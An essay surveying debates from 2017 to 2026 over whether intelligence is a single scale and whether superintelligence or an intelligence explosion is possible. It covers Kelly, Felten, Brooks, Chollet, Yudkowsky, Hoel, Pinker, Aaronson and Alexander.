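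Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Felten notes that all five of Kelly's counter-claims could be true and superintelligence could still exist, since it only has to outperform people. He gives the example of a center fielder in baseball, who needs separate skills to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. Every major-league center fielder is far better at the job than Felten, because they all beat him at each skill.

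Suppose system A scores 9 on one ability and 2 on another, while system B scores 3 and 8. Neither is better overall. Both average 5.5, but doubling the scale for the second ability would put B ahead, 9.5 to 6.5, and doubling the scale for the first instead would put A ahead, 10 to 7. System C, which scores 12 and 11, beats both A and B on each ability, and it still does under any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher. So "smarter than" can have a clear meaning for some pairs of systems and none for others, and Kelly's conclusion that it is meaningless doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions.

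Kelly can still say that this example doesn't show that anyone will build a system with the profile (12, 11). Felten thought it almost certain that machines would surpass people eventually, but his post doesn't argue for that. Extra dimensions also make it harder for a machine to beat people on all of them. If a machine has a 95% chance of beating people at any given ability, and the chances are independent, it has a 60% chance of beating them at all of ten abilities and an 8% chance at all of fifty. The odds are much better if abilities tend to rise together, so that the same improvement raises many of them. One reader of Felten's post added that people largely agree on the skills that make up playing center field and can measure them, but have no such list for intelligence.

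However, a system may not have to outperform humans on every dimension to be dangerous. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, includes a parable in which two roundworms, each with 302 neurons, debate whether far more capable creatures could exist. They also consider whether species can be ranked at all, since each has its own abilities and niche. A week later, builders flatten the worms' manure heap to make way for houses and a road. Being better than the builders at living on bacteria doesn't protect the worms. The parable isn't evidence about machines, but it shows that the difficulty of ranking species is a poor reason to feel safe.

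Kelly's own essay also contains a passage that is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. He lists about two dozen kinds of mind that might one day exist, to show how varied they could be. One is a general problem-solving mind without self-awareness. Another can create a greater mind that can create a greater one in turn, which is more or less the intelligence explosion. Kelly admits that he could be wrong and that some such outcome is possible, though he considers it highly unlikely.

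### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks objected more to how people judge machines than to the single scale. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) called "think" and "intelligence" suitcase words, and accused people who fear runaway AI of making "category errors in fungibility of capabilities". He compared them to someone who sees more efficient car engines and concludes that warp drives are coming soon. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) explained how the word "learning" misleads people. Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune, so people who read that a machine has "learned" something easily picture the wrong process.

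But Brooks's argument rests mostly on his distinction between performance on one task and wider competence, which doesn't depend on the words used. Someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also tell you what shape a Frisbee is, whether you can eat one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. In his essay for MIT Technology Review, Brooks said that the image-labelling programs of the time could answer none of these questions. Chess programs could beat any human, but they couldn't explain to a student why a type of move was good.

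This argument is about what observers can infer from a performance. People's abilities go together in familiar ways, so one performance can reveal a lot about a person. A machine may have reached the same performance by another route, and then the inference fails. Brooks was right about the systems he described, and he didn't claim that no machine would ever have broad competence. He wrote that he would like artificial general intelligence to exist, but that nobody had any real idea how to build it. He also recalled that many researchers had been wrongly sure that backpropagation, the learning method behind deep learning, had no future.

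His comparison with warp drives also assumes that a more general AI system would need new principles, as a warp drive would need physics that no car engine uses. It might, or it might need a larger version of methods that narrow systems already use, and nobody could tell which from the word "intelligence".

Chatbots now routinely answer questions like those about the Frisbee. In a later post, *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks extends his warning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He says they cannot reason by any reasonable definition, because they do not do what people do when they reason. Anyone could test his claim about Frisbees by asking the questions, but this claim is about method. A difference in method matters to users if it leads to failures on other tasks. Brooks thinks it does, but finding those failures requires giving the systems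 the tasks.

In the same post, Brooks says that human drivers cope with tornadoes and wind-borne plastic bags by using general abilities that have nothing to do with driving. A self-driving car without such abilities needs training for every rare event. Brooks therefore assumes that people have something like the general competence he finds missing in machines. Kelly denies that human minds are general-purpose at all, so their arguments can't simply be combined.

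Brooks also complained that people talk about future AI as if it were magic. He imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton couldn't explain it, so he wouldn't know its limits and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks concludes that claims about unlimited power can never be refuted. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky used a similar story for the opposite purpose, to argue that a more capable mind may find solutions we would not recognise. Somebody in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related. Both conclusions seem right, but they leave the actual limits of future AI unknown.

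### The no free lunch theorem

Yudkowsky was answering François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for deep learning. Chollet's 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* begins with a passage from 1965 in which I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good's definition, like Bostrom's, compares the machine with people one activity at a time.

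Chollet answered that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that all known intelligent systems are specialised, the octopus in being an octopus and the human in being human. He also said that a theorem from *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves the point "on an abstract level".

Wolpert and Macready consider a finite set of points, each of which has one of a finite set of values. A "problem" f gives a value to every point. A search method a examines one new point at a time, and may use the values it has already found to choose the next. Let d be the sequence of values it finds in m steps. Then for any two methods a₁ and a₂,

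Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum covers every possible problem. So if all problems count equally, every method does equally well on average, however one measures success from the values found. A blind choice of points does as well as the cleverest strategy.

A small example shows why. Three boxes stand in a row, and each either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible problems. A searcher may open two boxes and wants to find as many coins as possible. The table gives the average number of coins that each of three methods finds.

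| Method | All 8 problems | The 4 in which boxes 1 and 2 match | The 4 in which boxes 1 and 2 differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open box 1, then box 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open box 1, then box 2 if there was a coin, or box 3 if not | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Open box 1, then box 3 if there was a coin, or box 2 if not | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

If box 1 holds a coin, four of the eight problems are still possible. Box 2 holds a coin in two of those four, and box 3 also holds a coin in two. The coin in box 1 therefore gives the searcher no information about the other boxes, and no rule for using it can help. But if the boxes come from a factory that always fills boxes 1 and 2 alike, only four problems can occur, and a searcher who finds a coin in box 1 should open box 2 next.

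Wolpert and Macready accept that no practitioner faces all problems equally often. But they warn that structure helps only those who know what it is, a point Chollet's critics should take seriously. A searcher who knows that boxes 1 and 2 are related, but not whether they match or differ, still has no reason to prefer one method over another. The theorem also holds for some uneven mixtures of problems. In *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the 1997 paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian suspect that many papers would never be published if their authors had to explain how they got around the theorem.

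MIRI's reply to Chollet explains how a system can find out what the structure is. Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

on the next toss. Before any tosses this is 1/2, and after four heads in a row it is 5/6. Compare a rule that always gives heads 0.73. Nothing does better on a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but Laplace's rule is nearly as good after a couple of hundred tosses, and it can also cope with a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. People are more general again. On the sequence HTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of about 1/3 for heads, while a person sees the pattern and predicts each toss. On a fair coin, Laplace's rule does a little worse than always guessing 50–50, so its generality has a price, but a small one.

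This kind of learning works only if the future resembles the past in some way. Over all possible sequences of tosses, the theorem applies again and nobody can learn anything. But all machine learning depends on the same assumption, including the software that Chollet built. The theorem also applies to people, so if it ruled out general intelligence in the sense that matters, it would rule it out in humans, who farm, prove theorems and have walked on the Moon.

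Chollet doubted that a human brain in the body of an octopus would learn to use the tentacles or survive for more than a few days. Yudkowsky replied that the parts of the brain that control movement might resemble either the fixed rule, which can never learn, or Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. Laplace's rule would also start at 0.73, but after 1,000 tosses of the 7% coin its prediction would have fallen to about 0.13 and would still be falling. Experiments are needed to determine which comparison is more accurate. People controlling an octopus-like robot from a console could also use the rest of their intelligence, as they do when they learn to fly an aeroplane.

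### Specialists, generalists and trade-offs

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made the fullest attempt to use the "no free lunch" idea to argue against superintelligence, in a July 2017 essay that he later republished in The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel admits that the theorem counts every possible problem, however unlikely, so he doesn't rely on the proof. He instead proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, learning and engineering: adapting something to one purpose makes it worse at others.

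His main argument is an analogy with a "superorganism" that would be fitter in every environment than the best creature now living there. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any bacterium, and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He says that anyone can define such an animal but nobody can construct one. He argues that, similarly, no single brain or network could play perfect Go, spot two matching pixels on a screen at a glance, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers and plan to take over the world. A generalist that did fairly well at everything would lose to specialists in each field.

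But a superintelligence only has to do better than people, who are far from perfect at all these things. It doesn't have to factor numbers better than a specialist program if it can run that program, just as an accountant doesn't have to do arithmetic better than her calculator. An animal has to carry and feed its equipment, but software can change its arrangement for the task at hand, as one of Hoel's readers pointed out. The reader added that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, despite "no free lunch".

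The same reader accepted that trade-offs must begin somewhere, but said that people might be far from that limit. The profiles used earlier show why this matters. Suppose each point of ability uses one unit of some scarce resource, such as energy or memory. If no system can have more than 11 units, (9, 2) and (3, 8) are both at the limit. Any gain in one ability then requires a loss in the other, and (12, 11) is impossible. If the limit is 30 units, (12, 11) is possible because it uses only 23. Hoel's principle and Kelly's maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension are true in both cases. Ruling out superintelligence would also require evidence that people are close to the limit. Kelly asks what evidence there is that we aren't already at the maximum, but his question is not evidence that we are.

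In 2017, Hoel could cite the limits of existing machines as evidence. Networks trained on one task did badly on others, and research by Julian Togelius, who builds programs that play computer games, had found that no program did well across a range of fairly similar games. Hoel has since added a note saying that individual agents can now do very well across multiple tasks, and that he expects to see "human-equivalent" general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

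### Limits outside the mind

Even if a machine were better than people at every mental task, Davis, Kelly and Chollet would doubt that it could do as much as Bostrom feared. Davis notes that Bostrom attributes humanity's power to a fairly small increase in brain size. But much larger increases earlier in evolution gave other animals no such power, Davis argues, so a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. By Gwern's figures, elephants have 267 billion neurons and humans have 86 billion, so the number of neurons alone doesn't determine which species has more power. Gwern thinks, however, that the elephant's huge body uses up many of its neurons.

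Davis also argues that speed only saves time. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do whatever B does for anyone willing to wait ten times as long. This holds when only the result matters, but not when the machines are competing to finish first. MIRI replied that a machine that thinks a million times faster than a human would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. MIRI conceded that thinking speed might matter less if a breakthrough required a massive particle accelerator, because somebody would have to build it first.

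Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that to cure cancer or slow ageing, researchers need experiments on living cells, whose metabolism nobody can speed up. He adds that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out.

Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If thinking takes up a share t of the time in a project, and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes

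1 / ((1 − t) + t/k)

times faster. If half the time goes into waiting for cells to grow, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project only twice as fast. Yudkowsky guessed in MIRI's reply that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, without new experiments in physics or biology, progress in AI might be 50 times faster. By the formula, this would mean that thinking takes up about 98% of the time in AI research. So Kelly and Yudkowsky could both be right about different fields. A great deal then depends on the figure for AI research itself, on which nobody had good evidence in 2017.

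Chollet argued that our environment, rather than our brains, already limits what we achieve. If brains were decisive, he said, people with extremely high IQs would have extraordinary power, and they don't. Yudkowsky replied that people differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds. If a new mental mechanism needed ten genes, each found in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for evolution to favour the combination. A few geniuses are therefore unlikely to have complex machinery that others lack. He also proposed testing any argument of this kind by asking whether it would have proved that humans can't achieve much more than chimpanzees. Chollet's reasoning could be applied to chimpanzees, since they also live in an environment and even the cleverest of them have never developed advanced technology.

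Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Human skill at Go had developed over many generations, and no individual could have worked it all out alone. After three days of playing against itself, the program was far better than any human. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why another system couldn't do the same for scientific reasoning. But a computer can play a game of Go quickly, and the rules settle who has won. Biologists have no such rules for deciding which drug works, so they have to run experiments. Kelly's point that experiments are slow is therefore a better objection here than any argument about the number of dimensions.

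Chollet also argued from history that many systems already improve themselves, including science, armies and investments, but that bottlenecks appear and their progress is linear or levels off. Yudkowsky called this false, because the world economy has grown exponentially as people found ways round one shortage after another. He broadly agreed that science had recently advanced at a steady pace, but he blamed human bureaucracies for this. Chollet's examples show that a feedback loop needn't cause an explosion, but they don't rule out that one could.

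Other writers thought that intelligence would become steadily harder to improve. Ramez Naam, who writes about technology, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replied that the AI could at least copy itself, making a successor equally intelligent. He also objected that Naam held the amount of computing power fixed. Under Naam's square law, a million times more computing power would still make an AI a thousand times more intelligent. If each step in intelligence instead doubles the computing power required, the same increase allows only about 20 steps, and its significance depends heavily on how much difference each step makes.

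Gwern doubts that hard problems limit machines as much as computational complexity theory suggests. The theory is often about finding an exact solution in the worst case, but an approximate solution is usually good enough. For example, nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest route through every large set of cities, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

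Small advantages can also add up. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that the 2016 version of the program Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, with no draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. This kind of edge is decisive in chess because the opponent loses whatever the program gains. Research on ageing involves no such opponent, and a researcher who is slightly better at choosing experiments still has to wait for results from the cells.

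## 2022–2023: Pinker, Aaronson and Alexander on whether intelligence is like horsepower

The critics of the 2010s mostly wrote about machines that each did one kind of task. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model trained to predict the next piece of a text. It could also translate, write short programs and answer questions without separate training for each task, but it made absurd mistakes. By 2022 several academics and bloggers were arguing by email about whether much larger models of the same kind could do all the intellectual work that people do. Steven Pinker, Ernest Davis, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter found the mistakes more revealing than the successes. Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, took the opposite view.

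*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), published in June, contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's response, and Pinker's reply.

### Horsepower and gadgets

Pinker thought the question was badly framed, because he considers the concept of "general intelligence" meaningless. He made an exception for *g*, which he has long defended as a measure of differences between people. In his view, *g* aggregates many things that make a brain efficient, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of nerve signals, but it isn't a mechanism. He compared it to horsepower, which is a meaningful figure but doesn't explain how cars move.

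The comparison describes *g* well, but it also helps Pinker's opponents. In the 18th century James Watt used horsepower to tell customers how many horses a steam engine could replace. Later engines were far more powerful than any team of horses and otherwise nothing like a horse, but the unit still made sense. However, predicting what more horsepower will achieve requires knowing how the machine works. Where air resistance is the main obstacle, for example, a car needs eight times the power to go twice as fast, and more power won't help it float.

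Pinker suggested that intelligence, if it is to mean anything, should mean "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they add up an agent's success over all environments, while Pinker inferred that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He pointed out that a basketball strategy can be smart for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose, or smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules. He concluded that engineers will never produce an omnipotent superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

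One of Aaronson's readers, Andrew Gauthier, noticed that this argument goes from a claim about strategies to a claim about the systems that produce them. A strategy may suit only one set of rules, but the same player can learn both sets, and can also drive a car. The number of environments therefore doesn't determine the number of mechanisms.

Pinker also asked why anyone would want a generalist. The best automatic driver doesn't have to be a good babysitter, and he saw no more reason to copy human intelligence than to copy the fragile human body. This argument about incentives would fail if a general system turned out to be the cheapest way to get many specialised ones. Gauthier thought it might also fail because even a narrow job can require broad knowledge, since a machine that empties dishwashers will sooner or later find a cat on the counter or a child in the way. The computer scientist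 Boaz Barak, who placed himself between Pinker and Aaronson, thought one could define a "useful general intelligence" as a system that does better than the average worker in 80% of professions. He counted it in favour of such systems that the same models were good at completing both text and computer code.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence, and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said in a given situation, but thinks a thousand times faster. He said that, given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The arithmetic is about right, because Einstein took one year and eleven years, and a thousandth of those times is about nine hours and four days.

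If thinking is a kind of computation, such an AI could in principle work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson only wanted an example that nearly everyone would call superintelligent, so that the remaining question would be one of engineering. He didn't expect real systems to work this way, and he conceded that all progress in AI so far might have covered 0% of the distance to such an AI.

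Then he added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker, who could all work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thought they would quickly become the main intellectual force on Earth. This part of the example matters most for the suitcase objection, because faster hardware would speed up both Austen and Ramanujan, whether or not their talents had anything in common. The society of fast minds would be formidable even if intelligence were a collection of unrelated abilities.

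Pinker replied that current AI wasn't heading in this direction. Einstein visualised physical situations and manipulated equations, he said, while engineers would train a network on billions of solved physics problems and hope it absorbed the patterns. He also joked that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", since Einstein had been wrong about quantum physics and had thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell had wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons until it accepted such a government. Pinker doubted that anyone would call a machine superintelligent for producing advice like this in nanoseconds.

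Under the usual field-by-field definition of superintelligence, this is a fair criticism of a single fast Einstein, but a weaker one of a community of fast experts. Another reader, Joshua Zelinsky, added that a system could be dangerous without being able to write novels or judge politics well.

Pinker next replied that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold increase in speed would hardly help in the search for a true one. For example, if each extra bit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, a scientist who could check every theory of up to 40 bits could, at a thousand times the speed, check every theory of up to about 50 bits, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Pinker said that progress depends on looking in the tiny part of the space of theories where true ones are likely to be, which takes quality rather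 than speed.

Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before anyone speeds it up. This rejoinder works for any theory Einstein found, since a search that took him eleven years would take the simulation four days, whatever method he used. But it doesn't show how many more theories he would have found in a thousand years. If each new discovery took a thousand times as much thought as the last, the extra speed would yield only one more. Aaronson accepted that Einstein might not have achieved much more with a millennium and all of modern knowledge, but he considered that a radical position that would need an argument.

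Davis doubted that speed had much to do with genius. He imagined a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejects relativity, atoms and Darwin, though his IQ might be as high as Einstein's. At a thousand times the speed, this man would presumably write thousands of mediocre papers. Davis also thought that a great novel comes from a lifetime of experience, so a faster Jane Austen could have written *Pride and Prejudice* in minutes, but her next book might not have been *Emma*. Aaronson asked what Davis would say if the machine produced a thousand unknown novels that literary scholars, who had never read Austen, judged to be as good as hers. Aaronson had assumed both speed and talent, and the example of the mediocre scientist shows only that speed can't replace talent, not that it adds little to it.

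Pinker ended by arguing, as Kelly had, that experiments take time however fast scientists think, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Aaronson had already said that his Einstein would have to wait for human physicists to do experiments. The wait matters less when people already have a lot of evidence they haven't understood. A reader, Mateus Araújo, reckoned that the physics behind special relativity was in place by 1862. If so, a fast enough thinker could have worked out special relativity 43 years early and general relativity 53 years early, without any new experiments.

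### Would *g* still mean anything beyond the human range?

In July, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson passed on a question from the writer Sarah Constantin. Pinker defends *g* as a valid measure that accounts for much of the variation in people's test results and correlates with physical features of the brain. Constantin asked why it would be unreasonable to extrapolate *g* well past the highest level yet seen in a human, even if not to infinity.

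Pinker answered that *g* is irrelevant to AI. It describes differences among people within a narrow human range, and it exists only because their scores on different tests correlate. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car. Cars with more powerful engines may also tend to have better suspension and sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work. Pentathletes who swim well also tend to fence and shoot well, but that doesn't help anyone design a "superathlete". He added that if superintelligence meant extremely high scores on IQ tests, it had existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could repeat strings of digits far better than any person.

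The digits example shows the problem with extrapolating from a correlation alone. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.72 among people. People who are three standard deviations above the mean in one will average about 2.2 above the mean in the other. The estimate works because the same things, such as health and schooling, affect both abilities in most people. A pocket calculator is far more than three standard deviations better than people at arithmetic, but that doesn't imply it has a large vocabulary. Its designers gave it that ability by other means, so the human correlation doesn't apply to it.

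Constantin's question is harder to dismiss if it is about causes. Pinker himself thinks *g* is probably a global measure of "neural fitness", which reflects things like the amount of neural tissue and the speed of its signals. If he is right, at least some of the causes of *g* are physical quantities that can be larger in a machine than in any human brain. We can't tell from the human data whether increasing them further would keep improving every ability or only some. Engineers would have to build larger systems and test them to find out.

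### Superman, square circles and the general-purpose computer

Pinker also argued that "superintelligence" isn't coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable", which he said was more than a quibble about a word. He compared it with "superpower". Anyone can define that word as flight, X-ray vision, enormous strength and so on, and would recognise Superman, but Pinker said that no single physiology gives a creature all of these powers. Steroids increase strength and speed, but he thought it silly to conclude that larger doses would lead to superpowers. Engineers do build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but they use a different technology for each.

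Aaronson thought this was a different claim from the one Pinker had made in June. He considered a concept coherent if we could recognise an instance of it. By that test a perpetual-motion machine is a coherent concept, even though physics forbids it, but a square circle is not. If superintelligence is coherent in the same way, the dispute is about whether it can exist, and Aaronson saw no reason to think the human brain was near the limit of possible intelligence. The width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply restricted the brain's size, and evolution never selected it for algebraic number theory.

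Pinker objected to the test because he could also say that he would recognise a square circle, since it would have four equal sides and all its points would be the same distance from the centre. He said he used "incoherent" to mean that superintelligence corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world and is a projection of our imagination.

Aaronson's test is indeed loose, but the explanation no longer includes the stronger criticism. Plenty of real things don't correspond to a single phenomenon, and people imagined many inventions before anyone built them. Aaronson illustrated this with the smartphone. A 19th-century sceptic told about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, ordering food and doing difficult calculations could reasonably ask why anyone would bundle such different abilities together, as if one "superpower" lay behind them all.

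This is the best answer to the comparison with Superman, because a general-purpose computer really does perform all those functions with one mechanism, which can carry out any procedure that someone writes into its instructions. But the example also supports Pinker in one respect, because programmers wrote the software for music and the software for ordering food separately, and a computer that played music well was no closer to ordering dinner.

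Pinker answered that people in the 1960s expected nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which we still don't have because they would be very hard to make and their benefit is doubtful. These examples don't settle whether AI is more like the computer or the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner. Aaronson thought that he and Pinker disagreed mostly about the timescale, and that his imaginary sceptic would have been right to warn engineers that they faced a century of hard work.

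### Alexander's bundles and blobs

A year later Alexander answered the charge that people who fear an intelligence explosion believe in a perfect essence of intelligence. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), he argues that their view requires only that intelligence exist in the fuzzy way most things do. He describes a concept as a bundle of useful correlations.

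Alexander's example is strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother sums up many smaller claims, such as that Tyson would beat her at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights. These claims are usually either all true or all false, so using one word saves time. The word is less useful for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might box better and the other lift more. If arm strength didn't correlate with grip strength or with winning fights, people might as well drop the word.

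Alexander then points out that people's scores on the verbal and math parts of the SAT, the American college admission test, correlate at 0.72, almost as closely as the grip strength of their two hands, at 0.76. So he thinks that if "strength" is a useful concept, "intelligence" is too. He accepts that the correlations are far from perfect. For example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov once scored 135 on an IQ test, which puts him in the top 1% but probably below some professors at the local university.

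Alexander successfully defends the word "intelligence" as applied to people, which is enough to refute the charge that it has no meaning. His analogy with strength is more awkward for machines. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs because both are made of similar muscle and belong to the same body. A crane can lift a lorry and a hydraulic press can crush a car, but neither can box or throw a ball. Engineers hardly ever ask which machine is "stronger" without naming the job. If AI systems were as different from one another as cranes and presses, "more intelligent" would tell people little about them.

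Alexander thinks they aren't so different. He describes a brain as a "blob" of neural network in a mildly clever arrangement that lets it learn whatever it wants. In his view, a larger blob with a cleverer arrangement and more training data will do better at a wide range of tasks, which explains why chimpanzees are smarter than cows and GPT-4 is smarter than GPT-2.

The evidence about brains is mixed. By Alexander's own figure, brain size correlates with intelligence at only about 0.2 among people, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation. People whose brains are two standard deviations larger than the mean would score 6 IQ points higher on average. Differences between species are much larger, and he cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel for the view that the number of neurons largely explains them. But elephants have about three times as many neurons as people. Alexander's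 formula can allow for this because it includes the arrangement of the blob as well as its size. But the arrangement is roughly what Pinker means by a mechanism, and Alexander gives no measure of it.

Alexander's main evidence comes from the history of AI. He recalls that for decades experts mocked the idea that adding "intelligence" could solve problems without anyone understanding them. They compared it to cramming more horsepower under a car's bonnet without worrying about pistons or spark plugs. OpenAI then tried the "giant blob of intelligence" strategy, and it worked. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had called this pattern the "bitter lesson". In Alexander's summary, clever plans to program understanding into a machine always do worse than adding computing power and data. He also quotes a joke by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of language processing, that his speech recogniser improved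 every time he fired a linguist.

Sutton's lesson is about methods, and a general method can produce a narrow machine. One of his own examples, Deep Blue, relied on massive search and could only play chess. GPT-4 is better evidence for Alexander because a single system translates, writes programs and passes exams. Pinker could still call it a gadget for extending text, as he described GPT-3. But if one gadget can do all this, the word no longer implies narrow abilities, and a forecast of "just better and better gadgets" is much less reassuring.

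Alexander exaggerates how little else OpenAI did. Before it released GPT-4, the company paid people to write and rank answers and trained the model on their judgments. Barak had also pointed out in the 2022 debate that a model ten times larger is usually only somewhat better, and that a model a hundred times larger costs ten thousand times as much to train. He therefore expected progress from size alone to be less abrupt than progress from new ideas.

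Alexander ends by imagining a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Someone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become even stronger, so a "strength explosion" makes sense without any mystical essence of strength. He thinks people have already had intelligence explosions, as when they invented writing or added iodine to the diet of those who lacked it. But iodine cures a deficiency only once, and writing took thousands of years to have its full effect. Neither set off a rapid series of improvements, each making the next easier. Alexander says he has shown only that an intelligence explosion is coherent, not that one will happen.

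### Pinker's statements of 2022, four years later

In June 2022 Pinker wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write an article or legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. This was slightly too strong even then, since companies such as Jasper were selling tools that used GPT-3 to write marketing copy. By the end of 2023 Google and Microsoft had put language models into their email programs. Lawyers had also started using them, and a New York judge had fined two attorneys and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

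Pinker's explanation has proved less accurate than his observation. He said that people weren't using GPT-3 for these jobs because its builders hadn't given it a way to represent intentions, which he considered the main purpose of human language. Its successors became useful for email and briefs even though nobody programmed such a representation into them. But the invented cases suggest that he was right to distinguish plausible text from competent work.

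In July 2022 Pinker wrote that automatic driving still seemed "years if not decades away" from surpassing people. Aaronson replied that the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, already seemed very near to human safety, at least as taxis in a city mapped in detail. By 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities. Its own researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would have expected from human drivers over the same 56.7 million miles. Pinker's "years" was therefore right for such taxis, though "decades" was too pessimistic. He had also said that success in driving came from engineering aimed at that problem, and Waymo's sensors and detailed maps are evidence for this. A car that can drive anywhere in any weather would be a harder test.

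Pinker's most general forecast was about mistakes. Alexander had predicted that each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before it. Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought that huge training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. In his 2026 reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander recalls that GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. GPT-4 could, and GPT-5 solved harder problems. He adds, repeating a claim by OpenAI, that one of the company's internal models recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

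Alexander clearly won this part of the argument. But Pinker had said in advance that even a model without such blunders would not show that AI was approaching general intelligence, "whatever that is". Because of this caveat, the failed forecast doesn't refute his conclusion, but the conclusion is also less informative. If no list of new abilities could count against the conclusion, it is a decision about how to use a word and gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to stop growing.

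### Pinker's later arguments

In early 2023 Pinker emailed with the political writer Richard Hanania about the subject. Hanania wondered whether long disputes about *g*, in which its defenders faced many poor objections, had led people to picture intelligence as a real thing on one linear scale that includes other species and machines. Even if this explains why some people find the single scale natural, they could still be right, and Aaronson doesn't mention *g* in his example of the fast Einstein.

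In a passage of the exchange that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker says that supporters of the argument that AI could cause human extinction add one dubious assumption to another until they are far from anything plausible, and that each link in the chain multiplies our ignorance. He is right that uncertainty accumulates. If an argument has seven independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all seven hold is 21%. But that is roughly the 20% chance of extinction that Alexander gave in June 2026, so the two men could agree about the chain and still disagree about whether such a risk is tolerable. Several chains may also lead to the same disaster, which would make the total risk higher than the risk from any one of them.

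Pinker kept to his account of intelligence. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch, he called intelligence "a gadget", an algorithm that solves certain problems in certain environments and maybe not others. In September 2026, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined and made the same case in his reply, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals through people to an omniscient machine. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

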